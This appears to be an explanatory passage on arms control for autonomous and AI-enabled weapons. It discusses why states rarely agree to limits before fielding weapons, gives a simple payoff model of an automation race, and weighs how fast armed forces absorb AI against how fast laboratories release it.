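Governments might avoid some of these problems by agreeing on rules before they field the weapons, but they rarely do. *Controlling Tomorrow* (Canfil 2019, revised 2026) explains why states usually limit only weapons that at least one of them already has. A state in the lead keeps its technology secret so that rivals cannot copy it, but its rivals are secretive too, so it can't see how fast they are catching up. By the time it finds out, the technology is usually emerging or already in service. Canfil supports the argument with two little-known cases, weather weapons and deep-sea launch systems, and with data on early agreements since 1850. Early restraint appeals only to an unusually far-sighted government that suspects its lead will be short.

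In the harbour game, a government can lose heavily by overestimating its lead. Suppose it can automate alone until its rival catches up, both automate afterwards, and it weighs ten years equally. If it predicts a seven-year lead, it expects to gain 7 points during the lead and lose 6 afterwards, compared with mutual restraint, so it automates. If the lead lasts only two years, it gains 2 points and loses 16. A leader who expected to stay ahead for much more than a year would have little reason to accept limits, though Trump's belief that China is at least a year behind in AI does not by itself explain his reluctance to accept them.

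Perry World House accepts that governments want to stay flexible while a technology is new, citing Canfil's 2026 article *The Opacity Trap*. But its researchers think critics overstate how quickly AI will make an agreement obsolete. They argue that the pace that matters for reducing risk is how fast armed forces can absorb the technology into their organisations. That process is slow enough for an agreement reached now to cover capabilities that will remain in flux for "years rather than months". Because much of the technology comes from companies, some standards and testing practices are already public, and governments could refer to them without disclosing secret programmes.

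If armies are slow to absorb automation, their rivals have more time to catch a breach. Suppose an army needs four years to buy new systems, retrain its crews and rewrite its procedures before automation gives it any advantage. If its rival notices the retraining after three years and responds, the violator never gains that advantage.

The argument is most convincing for nuclear command, the subject of the Perry World House project. It is less convincing for drones, because Ukrainian and Russian crews keep changing their equipment and tactics during the war. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that the leading AI laboratories can alter global security faster than governments and international organisations can design rules. This claim and the earlier argument may both be correct, since a laboratory can release a powerful model long before an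 army learns to fight with it.

The time an army needs to learn to use autonomous weapons offers little protection once it has learned. A crew trained to use its weapons both with and without human approval can stop asking for approval in the middle of a battle, without any new equipment, recruits or doctrine that a rival could notice.
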